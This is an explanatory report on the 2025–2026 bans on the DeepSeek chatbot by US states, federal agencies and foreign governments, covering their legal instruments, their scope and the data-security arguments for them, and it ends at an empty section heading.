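# US state government bans on the DeepSeek AI app, early 2025

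## DeepSeek's release and the state bans that followed

In early 2025, more than a dozen US states barred public employees from using DeepSeek, a chatbot from a Chinese company of the same name, on government phones, computers or networks. Texas announced its ban on January 31, eleven days after the company released the model that made it famous, and New York and Virginia followed in February. StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025) listed twelve states by April 14 but omitted at least two, North Carolina and Oregon. The bans apply only to government use, so private citizens in all these states can still use the app on their own phones.

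### The company, its models and its app

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in July 2023, and the company belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou, China. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a large language model, which is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to answer questions and write. DeepSeek claimed that R1 performed on par with the leading models after using less than $6 million worth of computing power, a figure that some in the industry doubted, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech reported the next month. The stock market still reacted, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost $593 billion of market value in one day, a record according to Fordham IPLJ's *TX, NY, VA, and IA State Governments Ban DeepSeek on Government Devices* (2025). DeepSeek's chatbot also became the most downloaded app on Apple's App Store, Confino (2025) reported in Fortune.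 It reached the top of the US chart on January 27, according to a timeline in the Tennessee AI Advisory Council's *DeepSeek AI Security Assessment* (2025).

"DeepSeek" can mean a company, a family of models or an app, and it matters which one a ban names because people can use the models in three ways. Most use the DeepSeek app, a chatbot that the company runs on phones and on a website. Under the company's privacy policy, user data goes to servers in China. Software developers can instead pay for DeepSeek's programming interface, which lets their own products send text to the company's servers and get an answer back. People using those products may never see the name DeepSeek. People can also download a model's open weights, the published numerical parameters that make up the model, and run them on their own computers. Text entered into a downloaded copy stays with whoever runs it, instead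 of going to DeepSeek as it does with the app and the interface.

The Tennessee council that advises the state's government on AI warned that vendors might build cheap DeepSeek models into software the state already trusted, or pass state data to China through the programming interface. It wanted contracts to prohibit both.

### The TikTok precedent

States could move within days because they had already barred TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance, from their equipment in late 2022 and 2023. According to Government Technology's *Where's DeepSeek Banned?*, more than half of state governments eventually did so. StateScoop noted the parallel with the TikTok bans as soon as Texas acted on DeepSeek.

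States used different legal instruments to ban TikTok. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas sent a directive to state agencies on December 7, 2022, and the state later added a statute. On December 13, Governor Kim Reynolds of Iowa instructed the state's chief information office to ban TikTok from state-owned devices and to stop agencies from holding TikTok accounts (Office of the Governor of Iowa, 2022). Virginia used an executive order, and North Carolina used a policy from its IT department.

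Most states that acted on DeepSeek used both a device ban and a network block. A device ban forbids people to install or use an app on equipment that a government owns, leases or manages. A network block stops any device, including an employee's own phone, from reaching the service through a government's network. Several states only had to add DeepSeek to an existing ban list.

### Texas

On January 31, 2025, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's departments of Public Safety and Information Resources to add six products to the prohibited technologies list, which covers products that state employees and contractors may not use on state devices or on personal devices used for work. *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2025) lists the six as DeepSeek, two social media apps (RedNote and Lemon8), and three stock-trading apps (Webull,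 Tiger Brokers and Moomoo).

The Office of the Texas Governor's *Model Security Plan for Prohibited Technologies* (2023) had set the rules for products on the list in January 2023. The plan applies to state agencies and public universities, which must remove a listed product from every state-issued device and block it at the firewall. Employees and contractors may not do state business, including reading state email, on a personal phone that has the product installed. Such a phone must also stay out of rooms and video meetings the agency has labelled sensitive. Only the head of an agency can grant an exception, for law-enforcement investigations "or other legitimate business uses", and must report it to the Department of Information Resources. Universities may make an allowance for students who read their university email on their own devices.

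A separate law covers cities and counties. Senate Bill 1893, the Texas Legislature's *Use of Certain Social Media Applications and Services on Governmental Entity Devices* (2023), added Chapter 620 to the state's Government Code and extended the TikTok ban to courts, municipalities, counties and special purpose districts. Each had to adopt a policy against installing or using any "covered application" on devices it owns or leases. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Model Covered Applications and Prohibited Technology Policy Now Available* (2024) set a deadline of November 20, 2024. The law's exceptions are narrower than those for the governor's list. They cover only law enforcement and information security, and they require documented measures to reduce the risk.

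DeepSeek is not a covered application under Chapter 620, which defines the term as TikTok, its successors from ByteDance, and any *social media* application that the governor names by proclamation. Abbott's proclamation named RedNote and Lemon8, while DeepSeek and the three trading apps were added only to the prohibited technologies list, according to The University Star, the student newspaper at Texas State University. *Updated Prohibited Technology Guidance* (McLarty, 2025), a notice to the Texas A&M University System, also marked only RedNote and Lemon8 as Chapter 620 apps. The DeepSeek ban therefore binds state agencies and public universities, but Chapter 620 does not require Texas cities or counties to follow it.

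McLarty, the system's deputy chief information security officer, also had to decide whether the ban covered DeepSeek's downloadable open-weight models, which the Department of Information Resources had not made clear. Since the list covers developers as well as applications, McLarty presumed that "DeepSeek" meant the company and all its products, and told the system's members to keep the downloadable model off their equipment along with the app and the website. A year later, TxDOT's *Prohibited Technologies* (2026) also listed DeepSeek among the developers whose products the state's transport department prohibits entirely.

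### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul announced New York's ban on February 10. Its text, reprinted in Long Island Business' *Governor Hochul Issues Statewide Ban On DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence For Government Devices*, is much shorter than the Texas rules. It prohibits downloading the DeepSeek app on government devices and networks that the state's Office of Information Technology Services manages. It does not list the people covered, and it has no exceptions and no rule for personal phones. The office's director, Dru Rai, called the decision consistent with an acceptable-use policy for AI that the state had adopted more than a year earlier.

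The ban covers only equipment that one office manages, so it missed a large part of the public sector. The State University of New York (SUNY) runs its own systems and told its campuses that the ban did "not formally extend" to them. SUNY still chose to match the ban, except for research. It required state-operated campuses to prohibit DeepSeek on the systems they manage and to warn staff and students against entering sensitive university information into any AI tool the campus had not authorised, including ChatGPT. Researchers with a legitimate need could still get access if their campus's vice president of research approved it in writing beforehand and its chief information security officer confirmed that the access posed no risk to campus systems. SUNY strongly recommended these steps to community colleges but did not require them.

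The ban was still in place in January 2026, when Zamer (2026), in *DeepSeek AI SUNY & state ban*, reminded both students and staff at the University at Buffalo that they could not use DeepSeek on university devices or networks.

### Virginia

Virginia issued the most formal of the early bans. On February 11, Governor Glenn Youngkin signed Executive Order 46, *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025), which he modelled on the December 2022 TikTok order. Employees and contract employees of state agencies may not download or use the DeepSeek app or the company's other apps on government-issued devices. People and firms under contract with the state may not do so on equipment the state owns or leases. No one may download or use the apps over the state's wireless networks, regardless of who owns the device.

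The exception allows agency employees to use DeepSeek for public safety purposes if the Secretary of Public Safety and Homeland Security certifies them. Anyone with the app on a government device had one day to delete it, and executive agencies had a week to confirm compliance in writing. Other parts of state government had to comply in a way that suited their technical means.

Universities read the order broadly. Virginia Tech's *Commonwealth of Virginia bans DeepSeek app and web access* (2025) said the app and website were now restricted on all university networks. James Madison University's *Executive Order Bans the Use of DeepSeek* (2025) said the ban covered both wired and wireless connections, although the order's operative clause on networks names only wireless ones. The order does not address open weights. It bans applications "developed by DeepSeek", which does not clearly cover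 a downloaded copy of R1 running inside another company's software.

The order stays in force until a later order amends or rescinds it. The Virginia IT Agency's *Commonwealth of Virginia Enterprise Architecture Standard (EA-225)* page still lists it as guidance, next to order number 30, which the agency marks as rescinded.

### The other states

State documents give a different order of bans from press accounts at the time, which called Texas the first state to ban DeepSeek and Virginia the third. Tennessee's IT division blocked DeepSeek on government devices and networks on January 30, a day before Texas Governor Greg Abbott announced his state's ban, though the public heard little of it until March. *TN AG Warns Consumers* (2025), released by the Tennessee Attorney General's Office on March 5, mentioned that the state had already banned DeepSeek on its phones and computers. The next day,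 the governor's office released *Gov. Lee Bans Manus, DeepSeek AI Platforms on Tennessee State Network* (2025), which announced the DeepSeek ban and added Manus, another AI service with Chinese ties.

North Carolina also acted before New York and Virginia, so Virginia was at least the fifth state to restrict the app. North Carolina's *Use of High-Risk Applications Policy* (2023) dates from the TikTok episode, and a revision that took effect on February 6, 2025 added DeepSeek to a list that already included TikTok and WeChat. Employees had 24 hours to comply and faced penalties up to dismissal. The policy covers personal phones only when they connect to the state network, and it exempts separate guest networks for the public. The state's chief information officer can approve exceptions in writing.

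Oregon followed Virginia a day later with a memo to agency directors from its chief information security officer, *Blocking Access to DeepSeek AI on State Resources* (Gherezgiher, 2025). The state's central IT office had already finished the block by the time agencies read it. Iowa's governor banned DeepSeek, RedNote and Lemon8 on February 19. StateTech calls the ban a directive to the Department of Management, while KDSN Radio's *Iowa's governor bans use of RedNote, Lemon8, DeepSeek in state government* (2025) calls it an executive order. In Pennsylvania a single department acted, when the state treasurer banned DeepSeek from Treasury devices and had the department's firewall block the app and website (Pennsylvania Treasury, *Treasurer Stacy Garrity Bans DeepSeek AI from Treasury Devices*, 2025).

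On March 3, Representatives Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to governors urging them to ban DeepSeek from all state government devices and networks (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, LaHood Urge U.S. Governors to Ban DeepSeek from Government Devices*, 2025). Both sat on the House Intelligence Committee and had introduced a federal bill against DeepSeek in February. StateTech counted 47 governors and the mayor of Washington, D.C., among the recipients. That count is consistent with the letter going to every state except Texas, New York and Virginia, the only three that the Office of Congressman Darin LaHood credited with a ban.

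Several states banned DeepSeek after the letter, but its influence is hard to judge. Tennessee had blocked DeepSeek five weeks before the letter. In Oklahoma, Governor Kevin Stitt ordered a security review on the day of the letter and banned DeepSeek on March 21, after the review was finished, according to his office's *Governor Stitt Bans DeepSeek on All State-Owned Devices Due to Security Risks* (2025). North Dakota's IT department, NDIT (2025), cited its own risk assessment. NDIT's *Prohibited Technologies Policy* (2025) later extended the state's device ban to the statewide government network, excluding university campuses. In Alabama, Governor Kay Ivey issued her ban the day after a task force on generative AI delivered its final report, according to Yellowhammer News' *Governor Ivey orders ban on Chinese-affiliated AI platforms from state IT systems*. Her memo also set up a framework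 for blocking other software from "countries of concern", according to the National Law Review's *More States Ban Foreign AI Tools on Government Devices* (2025).

Legislators led the effort in Georgia and Kansas. Georgia's SB 104 and Kansas's HB 2313, both under consideration in February, would have banned DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models from state devices. The Georgia bill's outcome is unclear. The Tennessee council's March timeline includes Georgia and Florida among the governments that had banned DeepSeek, but neither state is on StateTech's April list.

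Kansas did pass its bill. Startland News' *Kansas legislation banning DeepSeek passes to state Senate after swell of support* (2025) reported that the House approved it by 95 votes to 27 on March 7. Its sponsor, Nick Hoheisel, had first removed a sentence that would have required agencies to prohibit the installation of any app giving access to a banned platform. The final act, the Kansas Legislature's *Senate Substitute for House Bill No. 2313* (2025), is still broad. State devices may not access an "artificial intelligence platform of concern", state networks must block such platforms, and agencies must delete any accounts they hold. Law enforcement and cybersecurity investigations are exempt. The definition covers DeepSeek, any other model that the company owns or controls, and any model under the control of China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. Since it names the model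 and not just an app, it seems to cover downloaded copies of R1 too. The governor approved the act on April 8, and it took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert (2025). Lifting the ban requires a vote of the legislature, whereas a governor or an IT department can lift most of the others.

| Date in 2025 | State | Instrument | Reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 | Tennessee | IT division's block; governor's announcement on March 6 | Government devices and networks | Tennessee AI Advisory Council; Office of the Governor of Tennessee |
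| February 6 | North Carolina | Revised IT policy | State-issued devices; state network except guest networks | State of North Carolina |
| February 12 | Oregon | Security officer's memo | Executive-branch mobile devices and network | Gherezgiher |
| February 19 | Iowa | Governor's directive or order | State-owned devices | Fordham IPLJ; StateTech |
| February 20 | Pennsylvania (Treasury only) | Treasurer's ban | Treasury devices and network | Pennsylvania Treasury |
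| March | South Dakota | Ban under a 2023 executive order | Government-issued devices; government contractors | StateTech |
| March 5 | Nebraska | Executive order on software from affiliates of the Chinese Communist Party | State devices and networks | StateTech |
| March 6 | Arkansas | Governor's announcement | State devices | StateTech |
| March 10 | North Dakota | IT department's block, then a policy | State-issued devices, later the state network | NDIT |
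| March 21 | Oklahoma | Governor's ban | All state-owned devices | Office of the Governor of Oklahoma |
| March 26 | Alabama | Governor's memo | State devices and network | Yellowhammer News; National Law Review |
| April 8 | Kansas | Statute, in force from July 1 | State devices, networks and accounts | Kansas Legislature |

The rows for Iowa, South Dakota, Nebraska and Arkansas are based on press reports, and the Alabama row is based on press accounts of the governor's memo. The other rows come from the states' own documents.

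### The Texas list in 2026

Texas has since extended its restrictions well beyond DeepSeek. The Texas A&M System's *Prohibited Technology* (2026) explains that House Bill 127, a 2025 law, stops public universities from signing or renewing contracts for testing, tutoring or other education software on a published list. The list, on the Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board's *Prohibited Software/Applications/Developers* page, includes DeepSeek.

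Abbott made a larger change on January 26, 2026, when he added 26 names to the prohibited technologies list. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List* (2026) includes many of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors: Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Zhipu, StepFun and Baichuan. A state employee who lost DeepSeek in 2025 therefore cannot switch to Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi. Many of the other names have little to do with chatbots, such as the router maker TP-Link, the television makers Hisense and TCL, the battery maker CATL and the clothing retailer Shein.

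Abbott chose the names after a threat assessment by Texas Cyber Command, a state cybersecurity agency he had established the previous June, and made it the lead agency for identifying further threats. The separate list of covered applications, as reproduced by Texas Southmost College (2026), still contained only TikTok, Lemon8 and RedNote in February 2026, so Chapter 620 does not require Texas cities and counties to ban any of the 26 additions.

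## The bans by federal agencies and foreign governments

Federal bodies began restricting DeepSeek before any state did. The US Navy warned its personnel against using it on January 24, 2025, a week before Texas announced its ban. Each federal body made its own rule, and the federal civilian agencies (executive agencies outside the military and the intelligence services) had no common ban until the Department of Homeland Security issued one in July 2026. Several foreign governments barred officials from using DeepSeek, much as the states had, and some foreign privacy regulators took action against the company itself.

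### Separate federal bans in early 2025

The US Navy banned DeepSeek in an email to personnel, and its ban was stricter than most of the state bans because it also covered personal use.

The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's network, started blocking DeepSeek's service around January 28. Some staff had already been using it on work computers for days. Defense personnel could still use a DeepSeek model through Ask Sage, an approved platform that did not connect to the company's servers in China. The Pentagon in effect treated the app and the open weights differently, which few state bans did explicitly.

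The same week, the Chief Administrative Officer of the House of Representatives told congressional offices that DeepSeek was under review and that staff could not use it for official work or install it on official phones, computers or tablets. On January 31, a memo from NASA's chief AI officer barred employees from using DeepSeek on government-issued devices and networks, and from using it with the agency's data on any device.

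By mid-March, the Commerce Department had also banned access to DeepSeek on all government-furnished equipment. In a mass email seen by Reuters and quoted in Arpu's *US Commerce Department Bans China Based AI DeepSeek on Government Devices*, the department told staff not to "download, view, access any applications, desktop apps or websites" related to DeepSeek.

These early measures were instructions to staff and network settings. They were quick to put in place, but they left each agency to decide for itself and did little about software an agency might buy from a company that used DeepSeek's models.

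### From the House bill to the December 2025 law

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act in the House in early February 2025. Senators Jacky Rosen, Jon Husted and Pete Ricketts introduced a Senate bill, S. 765, later that month. Gottheimer and LaHood wrote to the governors in March.

The Senate bill would give the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, 60 days after enactment to develop standards requiring executive agencies to remove the DeepSeek app, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. OMB would have to consult the heads of the government's purchasing, cybersecurity, intelligence and defense bodies. The bill also covers any successor app or service from DeepSeek's owner, High-Flyer, or from another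 company High-Flyer owns.

The No Adversarial AI Act, proposed in late June, is broader. It would limit federal use of AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with narrow exceptions, according to a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2025).

In December 2025, Congress passed a DeepSeek provision for the intelligence agencies that was much narrower than either proposal. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* reproduces the full text. The section requires the Director of National Intelligence to develop standards for removing DeepSeek from the intelligence community's national security systems, including those that contractors run on its behalf. A national security system is, roughly, one that handles classified information or directly supports intelligence, military command or weapons. An unclassified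 payroll system would usually not qualify, even at an intelligence agency.

The section gave the director 60 days from enactment to develop the first standards, but it does not remove anything by itself. The standards had to include exceptions for national security purposes and research, along with rules to reduce the risk in those cases. The section applies to "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service," which clearly covers the chatbot, but it is doubtful that this covers a downloaded copy of R1.

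Section 1532 of the same act separately directs the Defense Department to keep AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer off its systems. Neither section applies to the ordinary office systems of civilian agencies such as the Treasury.

### How the government excludes a supplier

The ban on those systems relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which lets the government exclude a supplier from federal purchases and order agencies to remove its products. The act also created the Federal Acquisition Security Council. A senior Office of Management and Budget official chairs it, and its members come from the General Services Administration, the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Commerce, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to the council's final rule on GovInfo.

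An exclusion and removal order goes through these steps:

1. Someone refers a product or supplier to the council as a possible national security risk. The referral can come from inside or outside the federal government.
2. The council reviews public and non-public information about it.
3. If the council recommends an order, it notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to argue against the recommendation.
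4. The recommendation goes to three officials, each of whom can issue an order for a different part of the government. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defense agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence community.
5. Agencies covered by an order must comply. The supplier can challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

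Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) describes the referral, the review and the division of powers, and notes that a supplier has little recourse once an order is issued. Compliance is mandatory, according to a fact sheet from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025). This makes an order much stronger than a notice from one agency's IT department.

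The government took almost seven years to use this power. The first order, which became public in September 2025, was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. The Director of National Intelligence issued it, so it applied only to intelligence agencies and to systems holding especially sensitive intelligence. The DeepSeek order covers much more of the government.

### The 2026 order against DeepSeek

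Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on the council's recommendation. The public learned of the ban months later, on October 19, 2026, and the Federal Register published the order the next day. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the most detailed account of the order's terms, gives July 24 as the original release date on the printed order, but Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates Mullin's letter to June 26. July is more likely because a Reuters report, KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, also refers to a July memo.

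Under the order, agencies must immediately exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from purchasing. This applies to lists of approved products, service providers' equipment lists and online marketplaces, so an agency cannot avoid the ban by buying through an existing catalogue. Agencies must also remove the products they already have or seek an exception. The department justified both requirements mainly by the risk of sensitive data reaching the Chinese government.

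Both parts of the federal order extend to other companies' software, covering "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations." The limits of that phrase are in dispute. The order covers, for example, an office tool that a US company has built on DeepSeek's models, while New York's ban has no rule for such a tool.

The order does not cover civilian agencies' national security systems or their systems holding sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence that only specially cleared people may see. Under FASCSA, the Secretary of Homeland Security cannot issue orders for these systems. That power belongs to the Secretary of Defense or, for sensitive compartmented information, to the Director of National Intelligence.

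An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product needs written approval from CISA. Its request must give a "compelling justification," such as the effect on work critical to its mission or on the national interest, and describe any other ways to reduce the risk. Bot Mutiny puts the deadline at 60 days after the order was issued, while Johnson says agencies apply 60 days in advance. The notice does not explain how to count the days. If the period ran from July 24, it ended on September 22, almost four weeks before the order became public. An agency that received the order in July could have met that deadline, but a software company that first read about it in October would have been too late to persuade a government customer to apply.

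The order requires agencies to remove the products and encourages them, until removal is complete, to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, tighten logging and controls on data leaving their systems, and flag unusual activity.

### What contractors must do

Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reports that the order also applies to prime contractors, which deal directly with an agency, and to their subcontractors.

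Contractors' duties come mostly from a standard clause in federal contracts, FAR 52.204-30. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that a contractor may not supply a banned product to the government or use one in performing the contract. The law firm Wiley adds in *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains* that contractors must check the government's website for new orders at least every three months. A contractor that finds a banned product in its work must report it within three business days.

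The word "use" is harder to apply. The National Law Review observed after the Acronis order that regulators had not explained what counts as prohibited use, which left contractors to guess. The problem is worse with an AI model than with a backup program, because a programmer might ask DeepSeek for help with a few lines of code and then deliver a product that contains no DeepSeek software.

The clause is still limited to work under the contract, so a company with one federal customer could let its marketing staff use DeepSeek for unrelated business. Organisations without federal contracts have no duties under it. Under the council's interim rule on GovInfo, orders do not require anyone to remove products from non-federal systems, except where they apply to a federal contractor or subcontractor. Private businesses and individuals can therefore keep using DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders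 removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) also reported. State governments can too, unless their own rules forbid it, so the federal order does not make the state bans redundant.

### The trade blacklist

Weeks before the July order, federal officials had reportedly held off on adding DeepSeek to the Commerce Department's Entity List. Awesome Capital's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a blog post from June 16, said they had also held off on adding more than 100 other firms that the government considered security risks. The post recounts a news report that relied on unnamed sources, so it is weaker evidence than a published order.

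The Entity List is a US trade blacklist. American firms need a licence to send a listed foreign company goods, software or technology covered by US export rules, and the government often refuses. A listing could make it harder for DeepSeek to get American chips and the tools for using them. It would not, by itself, stop anyone in the United States from opening the chatbot or downloading a model.

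A ban on government use restricts what officials can buy or run but does not affect the company's own supplies. The Entity List does little to protect an agency's data, because employees could still type that data into the app. Holding off on the blacklist in June was therefore consistent with issuing the order in July, and is not evidence that the government thought DeepSeek safe for official use.

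### Foreign bans on official use

Taiwan was among the first governments to restrict DeepSeek. On January 31, 2025, its Ministry of Digital Affairs told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use it, and a few days later the premier announced a full ban for government agencies. The ministry relied on existing rules against products that endanger national information security, much as several US states relied on the lists they had made to ban TikTok.

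On February 4, the head of Australia's Department of Home Affairs issued Direction 001-2025 under the Protective Security Policy Framework, the security rules for federal bodies. The direction requires departments and most agencies to find and remove DeepSeek products, apps and web services from government systems and mobile devices, and to prevent anyone from installing or using them there. It does not apply to government-owned corporations such as Australia Post.

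In South Korea, individual ministries decided whether to block DeepSeek, as US agencies were doing at the time. The defense, foreign and trade ministries were among those that blocked it on work computers in the first week of February, after the interior ministry urged public bodies to be careful about entering sensitive information into generative AI, including ChatGPT.

The Czech Republic followed in July 2025, when the government banned DeepSeek's products in the state administration and the national cybersecurity agency issued a warning about them. Operators of critical infrastructure, including those outside government, must take the warning into account when they assess their risks. The warning covers the app, the website and the programming interface, but exempts open models that an organisation runs locally. The US order of 2026 has no such general exemption.

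FDD presented the Czech ban as part of a growing international consensus and listed Italy among the countries with bans or similar warnings on government use. Italy's best-known measure, however, was a privacy order that protected the public's data and did not single out officials.

### Privacy orders against the company

Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek on January 28, 2025, what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority rejected that answer and on January 30 ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

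DeepSeek accepted a recommendation from South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission to suspend new downloads from February 15 while the commission examined how the company handled data. People who already had the app could keep using it. Downloads resumed on April 28, after the commission had found unlawful data transfers and DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy. The ministries had separately blocked DeepSeek on official computers, and the app's return to the stores did not lift those blocks.

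Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to stop unlawfully sending users' data to China or to withdraw its app from German app stores. When the company did neither, Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google on June 27 as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The report was a request to remove the app, though news coverage sometimes called it a ban. The law requires Apple and Google to review such a report promptly but lets them decide whether to remove the app.

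## The case for the bans: government data within Beijing's reach

The governors who banned DeepSeek argued that the app could give the Chinese government access to sensitive state information. Greg Abbott of Texas was the bluntest, vowing in his office's January 2025 announcement not to let the Chinese Communist Party "infiltrate our state's critical infrastructure through data-harvesting AI and social media apps." Glenn Youngkin of Virginia spoke of the need to "safeguard our operations and information" from the party (Office of the Governor of Virginia, *Governor Glenn Youngkin Bans DeepSeek AI on State Devices and State-Run Networks*, 2025). His order cited possible Chinese government access to user data and studies that had found unencrypted transmission and other flaws, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. Kathy Hochul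 of New York raised concerns about surveillance, data harvesting, censorship and the theft of "technology secrets" in an announcement that Long Island Business reprinted.

The Department of Homeland Security worded its 2026 order more cautiously. It wrote that use of DeepSeek by government employees or vendors "may result in the transfer of sensitive data to the PRC" (the People's Republic of China) and that this "could produce actionable intelligence," according to KSL. The department did not allege a specific theft.

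The officials' reasoning comes to four steps:

1. Some public employees will type sensitive material into the chatbot.
2. DeepSeek collects that material and stores it in China.
3. Chinese law lets the state demand it from the company.
4. The Chinese state would demand it and use it.

DeepSeek confirms in its own documents that it stores user data in China, and even on a sceptical reading, Chinese law leaves the company little room to refuse a request from the security services. Nobody has publicly shown that Beijing has made such a request.

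### What public employees might type

In their announcements, none of the three governors cited a case of a state employee giving DeepSeek sensitive data, but it is reasonable to expect that this would happen. Pentagon staff used the chatbot on work computers for days before the department's network agency blocked it, and chatbots are often most useful when people paste in the documents they are working on. Stewart Baker, a former senior official at Homeland Security and the National Security Agency, thought that what people tell DeepSeek would matter more to national security than anything they do on TikTok, according to Tau (2025) in *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company*.

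Employees who never type a secret into the app could still reveal something sensitive if the company knows who they are. NowSecure (2025), a firm that tests mobile apps, gave an example that it admitted was contrived. Two people ask which elements are commonly used as nanoparticles. Data from one device suggests that its user is a student writing a paper. The other person has the latest iPad and connects through FirstNet, the US network for emergency services, which would make them a target for spies.

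### What DeepSeek collects and where it keeps it

When DeepSeek released R1, its privacy policy let it collect users' dates of birth, email addresses, phone numbers and passwords, along with the text and images they entered, and store all of it in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data*. But Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, writes in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that the December 2024 policy did not address storage. In the policy of February 14, 2025, DeepSeek (2025) explicitly told users that it kept their information "in secure servers located in the People's Republic of China." A year later, DeepSeek (2026) told users that "we directly collect, process and store your Personal Data" in China.

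The company has therefore not moved its storage, despite a year of pressure from foreign regulators. In both versions it also reserves the right to share personal data with law enforcement and public authorities when it believes in good faith that doing so is necessary. Many Western technology companies have similar clauses, but DeepSeek's local authorities are Chinese.

DeepSeek's privacy policy listed "keystroke patterns or rhythms" among its types of data, according to Tom's Guide's *DeepSeek AI collects your keystrokes and may never delete them*. DeepSeek later told South Korea's privacy regulator that it had never collected this information in any country and had added the clause too early, while still designing the service. It has since deleted the clause, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

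More seriously, the same regulator found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without the users' consent between January 15 and February 15, 2025, according to RFA's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The policy had not disclosed these transfers. One recipient was Volcano, a Chinese cloud business affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It received the text of users' prompts and information about their devices and networks.

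DeepSeek admitted the transfers to Volcano. It said it used Volcano's cloud services to improve security and the user experience, and that Volcano was a separate legal entity from ByteDance. The regulator replied that none of this required sending whole prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on April 10.

The regulator estimated that the transfers might have affected 1.5 million users. That is exactly 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, so it may count returning users more than once. The finding is some of the best evidence about the app, because the regulator had documents from DeepSeek and the company admitted the central fact. It shows that users could not rely on the privacy policy to tell them which companies received their prompts, but not that any government received them. Nam Seok, who led the investigation, noted that ChatGPT and similar services transfer data abroad, and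 faulted DeepSeek for doing so without telling users or getting permission.

DeepSeek changed several other practices during the investigation. On March 17 it added a way for users to keep their prompts out of its AI training, and it later introduced age checks. It accepted only part of the regulator's recommendations, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

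All of this applies to DeepSeek's own service, not to downloaded copies of its models. For the models, Homeland Security gave a separate reason in its order, saying they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities."

### What Chinese law lets the state demand

Critics of Chinese technology cite the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) more often than any other law. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with" the state's intelligence work, "in accordance with law." The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* quotes two later articles that give intelligence agencies more concrete powers. Article 14 allows them to request "necessary support, assistance, and cooperation" from organisations and citizens. Article 16 allows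 their officers to enter restricted premises, question people, and "read or collect relevant files, materials or items."

Scholars disagree about how far the duty in Article 7 goes. Murray Scot Tanner, an American defense analyst, read the law broadly in Lawfare. He noted that it ties intelligence work to Xi Jinping's "comprehensive concept of national security," which could cover almost any military, economic, social or technological matter. On that reading, the law would seem to cover almost any government data.

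Gu Bin, a legal scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, argued in the Financial Times that Western readers often misunderstand Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law. He wrote that the law covers defensive work and does not authorise pre-emptive spying. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China’s National Intelligence Law* (2019) treats this argument as an attempt by the party's legal authorities to reassure foreigners, and calls the law's power "insidious and pervasive."

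Jeremy Daum made a more detailed case for a narrow reading in a 2024 piece for China Law Translate. Daum doubted that Article 7 was meant to force people to gather or share information. The article has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and the law's penalties apply to those who obstruct intelligence work. The words "in accordance with law" may also bring in other Chinese statutes, including the one that protects personal information. But Daum thought that in practice a company would still struggle to resist a direct request from the security services.

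This last point matters most for the bans because the governors' argument depends only on DeepSeek being willing to hand over stored prompts if an intelligence officer asked for them, which is still likely under Daum's reading. The scholars mainly disagree about whether Chinese companies must actively help with spying, and the governors' argument does not depend on that.

DeepSeek also has a weaker defence than some other Chinese companies. Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, submitted a legal opinion in 2018 arguing that the law did not apply to its subsidiaries and employees outside China. DeepSeek cannot make that argument about its chatbot, because a company registered in China runs it and keeps the data there.

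### Security flaws in the app and database

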